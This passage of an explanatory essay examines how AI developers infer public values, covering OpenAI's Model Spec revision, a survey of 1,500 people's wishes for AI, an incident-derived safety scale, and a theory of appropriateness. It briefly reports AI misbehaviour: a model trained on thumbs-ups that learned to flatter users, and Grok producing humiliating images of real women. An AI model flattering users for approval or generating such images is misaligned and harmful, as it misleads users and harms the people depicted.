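Some of this matches what objectors have asked for, but the overlap is poor evidence that the backlashes had any influence. People who complained about Recall and Muse Image wanted more control, and a model that follows social norms might be less likely to make a humiliating picture of a stranger. A company could also arrive at the same values by thinking about AI agents that send emails and spend money, which is closer to the reason OpenAI gave.

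The revision addresses the problem behind the sycophancy update. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise such considerations, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. This is a reasonable compromise between flattery and paternalism, though it will be harder to train a model to follow the rule than it was to write it.

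Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, but regretted that OpenAI had dropped or played down instructions to be kind, be curious and love humanity. He also contrasted its rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic now uses for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach may help a model deal with objections nobody has foreseen. But it is easier to see how a particular complaint influenced a list of rules, because a reader can compare two versions, while a slight change in a company's idea of good character would be much harder to detect.

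### What 1,500 people asked for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from the PRISM survey. Participants wrote two to five sentences as if instructing an AI model how to behave, so they weren't limited to preset answers as they would be in a ranking exercise. One researcher coded every answer for the values the participant asked for or rejected, and a second independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was only moderate, so small differences in the counts don't mean much.

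Forty-nine per cent of participants asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25 per cent. To find the values people disagreed about, the researchers divided the smaller of each value's positive and negative counts by its total mentions. The score is 0 when everyone is on the same side and 0.5 when people split evenly. The table shows the counts and scores for five of the values.

| Value | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it | Score |
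|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 | 0.33 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 | 0.23 |
| Influencing users' opinions, or bias | 12 | 5 | 265 | 0.04 |
| Privacy | 30 | 7 | 4 | 0.10 |

Participants only partly agreed on truthfulness, because they meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to cite reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a few wanted it to include unpopular views that they thought others were censoring. A reply about vaccines that satisfied someone who trusts expert consensus could seem like censorship to someone else.

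People also don't always choose the kind of answer they say they want. The researchers checked 50 of the survey participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 replies that contained factual claims. Nine of those replies had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The errors were mostly plausible, so these users had probably not noticed them. Training on their choices would still have rewarded the mistakes, much as training on thumbs-ups rewarded flattery.

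Averaging works worst for preferences like those about human-like behaviour. One participant wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while another found that idea very creepy. Of the people who took a clear side, 63 per cent wanted a human-like AI and 37 per cent didn't. A single default must disappoint one group, and a compromise might disappoint both. Personal settings are the obvious solution here, because one user's chatty assistant doesn't affect other users.

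Guardrails are harder to personalise because the person at risk may not be the user. A user could turn off the filters to write violent fiction without affecting anyone else, but could also use the unfiltered model to make fake nude images of a classmate. The study cites a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which would let people adapt a model to their taste as long as they respected certain community rules. That helps with tone and style, but it leaves open who sets the bounds, which many of the people who objected to guardrails were disputing.

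Only 41 of the 1,500 participants, less than 3 per cent, mentioned privacy, and not all of them asked for it. This count is a poor measure of how many people care about privacy. The question was about how an assistant should behave, and the answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote down whatever came to mind first. Someone could ask for a polite, accurate assistant and still be furious to learn that a stranger had made AI pictures from their Instagram account.

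### From reported incidents to a scale of values

Another way to find out what people value is to start with what has gone wrong. In *Seeking Human Security Consensus*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,126 incidents involving generative AI from news reports, incident databases, government disclosures and other sources. Four researchers read the descriptions line by line and sorted them into 31 concepts, which they merged into 12 categories in three layers. The lowest covers basic human safety, the middle covers widely shared expectations such as fairness and reliability, and the top covers values that vary between cultures and political systems.

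A report of a chatbot giving a distressed user advice on self-harm, for example, would belong in the category "Encouraging Suicide and High-Risk Behaviors", in the layer for basic human safety. The researchers then turned each category into tests. In the tests for this one, a text model receives an emotional plea for help with self-harm, an image model is asked for a supposedly educational picture that shows a dangerous object as safe, and a video model is asked to present a hazardous stunt as a handy household trick. One person's bad experience with a model can therefore become a test for other models.

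The researchers ran the 90 text tests on six models, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4 averaged 9.25, GPT-5.1 averaged 9.20, and DeepSeek v3 averaged 5.58. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The six models scored highest on basic safety, at 8.10, and lowest on the middle layer, at 7.42, so they were somewhat better at avoiding severe harms than at fairness and accuracy.

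He and colleagues also set aside a quarter of the incidents and found that they all fitted the existing categories. This suggests that more incidents of the same kind would not have changed the scale. It doesn't show that the scale covers everything people value, because those incidents came from the same sources as the rest. Journalists and databases record dramatic harms to identifiable people far more readily than a slow fall in commissions for illustrators.

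The paper's title refers to consensus, but an incident report shows only that somebody thought something had gone wrong. The reports about Grok's pictures reflected very wide agreement, whereas a report about a chatbot's political bias might split the country roughly in half. The top layer of the scale allows for such differences, but a research team at Nanjing University still had to decide which values belong in that layer and which are non-negotiable.

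Most importantly, incidents can enter the collection for reasons that the tests can't detect. The researchers' list of risks includes unauthorised use of data, which many artists complain about. But their tests examine what a model produces, so an image generator could pass every test even if its developer trained it on pictures used without permission.

### Public disapproval as a source of norms

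*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2024) starts from behaviour, whereas surveys and incident collections treat values as something to discover and write down. People act differently at a funeral, in a job interview and among old friends, usually by asking themselves, in effect, what someone like them does in that situation. On this theory, communities establish what is appropriate through sanctions, encouraging some behaviour and showing disapproval of other behaviour until people expect the pattern. The theory doesn't require people to agree on the same underlying values.

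This theory fits several of the backlashes fairly well. Google's AI could already alter pictures in the Gemini app, and people protested when Google put a similar tool inside Google Earth. A norm about what belongs in a reference tool would explain the difference, while a general rule about fake images would not. Nobody had needed to state that norm before, and the outcry helped establish it. A developer that accepted the theory would spend less time looking for universal principles and more time learning what each setting requires.

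The theory also helps explain the sycophancy episode. A thumbs-down is a small sanction, but each user gives it in private and only for themselves. Flattery easily avoids this sanction because the only person judging it is the one being flattered. It is more likely to be criticized when friends, doctors and strangers can see it too.

Sanctions are a more reliable guide to what people will tolerate than to what is right. Communities have punished plenty of harmless behaviour, and an outcry may come from a small, conspicuous part of a community. Some people also have more power to impose sanctions than others. xAI changed the Grok app after Apple rejected it, but the women in Grok's pictures had no comparable sanction to apply. A developer that trained its models on whatever provoked sanctions would mostly be teaching them the preferences of people with the power to impose them.

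### Objections that no change to a model's replies can answer

All these methods produce rules, scores or ratings for a model's behaviour, but many of the objections in recent backlashes concern the company's behaviour. Contributors to Adobe Stock objected that Adobe had trained Firefly on their pictures without letting them opt out. Instagram users objected to a default. Actors feared that Tilly Norwood would take their work. Training a chatbot or image generator to produce better output cannot resolve any of these objections.

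Training can even make an unresolved objection look resolved. A developer that measured its response to artists by how often its image generator refused to imitate them could report steady progress even if it never sought the consent or made the payments the artists wanted.

A model specification could also contain promises about the company. OpenAI's October 2025 version already has a few, such as a commitment that OpenAI will tell the public when it significantly changes how its models behave. Mowshowitz found the principles in that part of the Spec unchanged a year later. A promise about training data or layoffs would fit there, but people would have a better chance of enforcing it if it were in a contract like Adobe's.

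The people with the strongest objection may also be missing from the data altogether. Averaging reduces a minority's influence but still counts its ratings. When a user asks for a video of a colleague and likes the result, only the user rates it. Recruiting more raters or weighting them more fairly wouldn't help unless the developer also asked the people depicted, or decided in advance that other people's ratings can't substitute for their consent.

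OpenAI's privacy promise has a similar gap. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to protecting "individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". This doesn't cover people who have never interacted with the AI, who may include an illustrator whose portfolio helped to train a model or a passer-by in the background of someone's holiday photograph.
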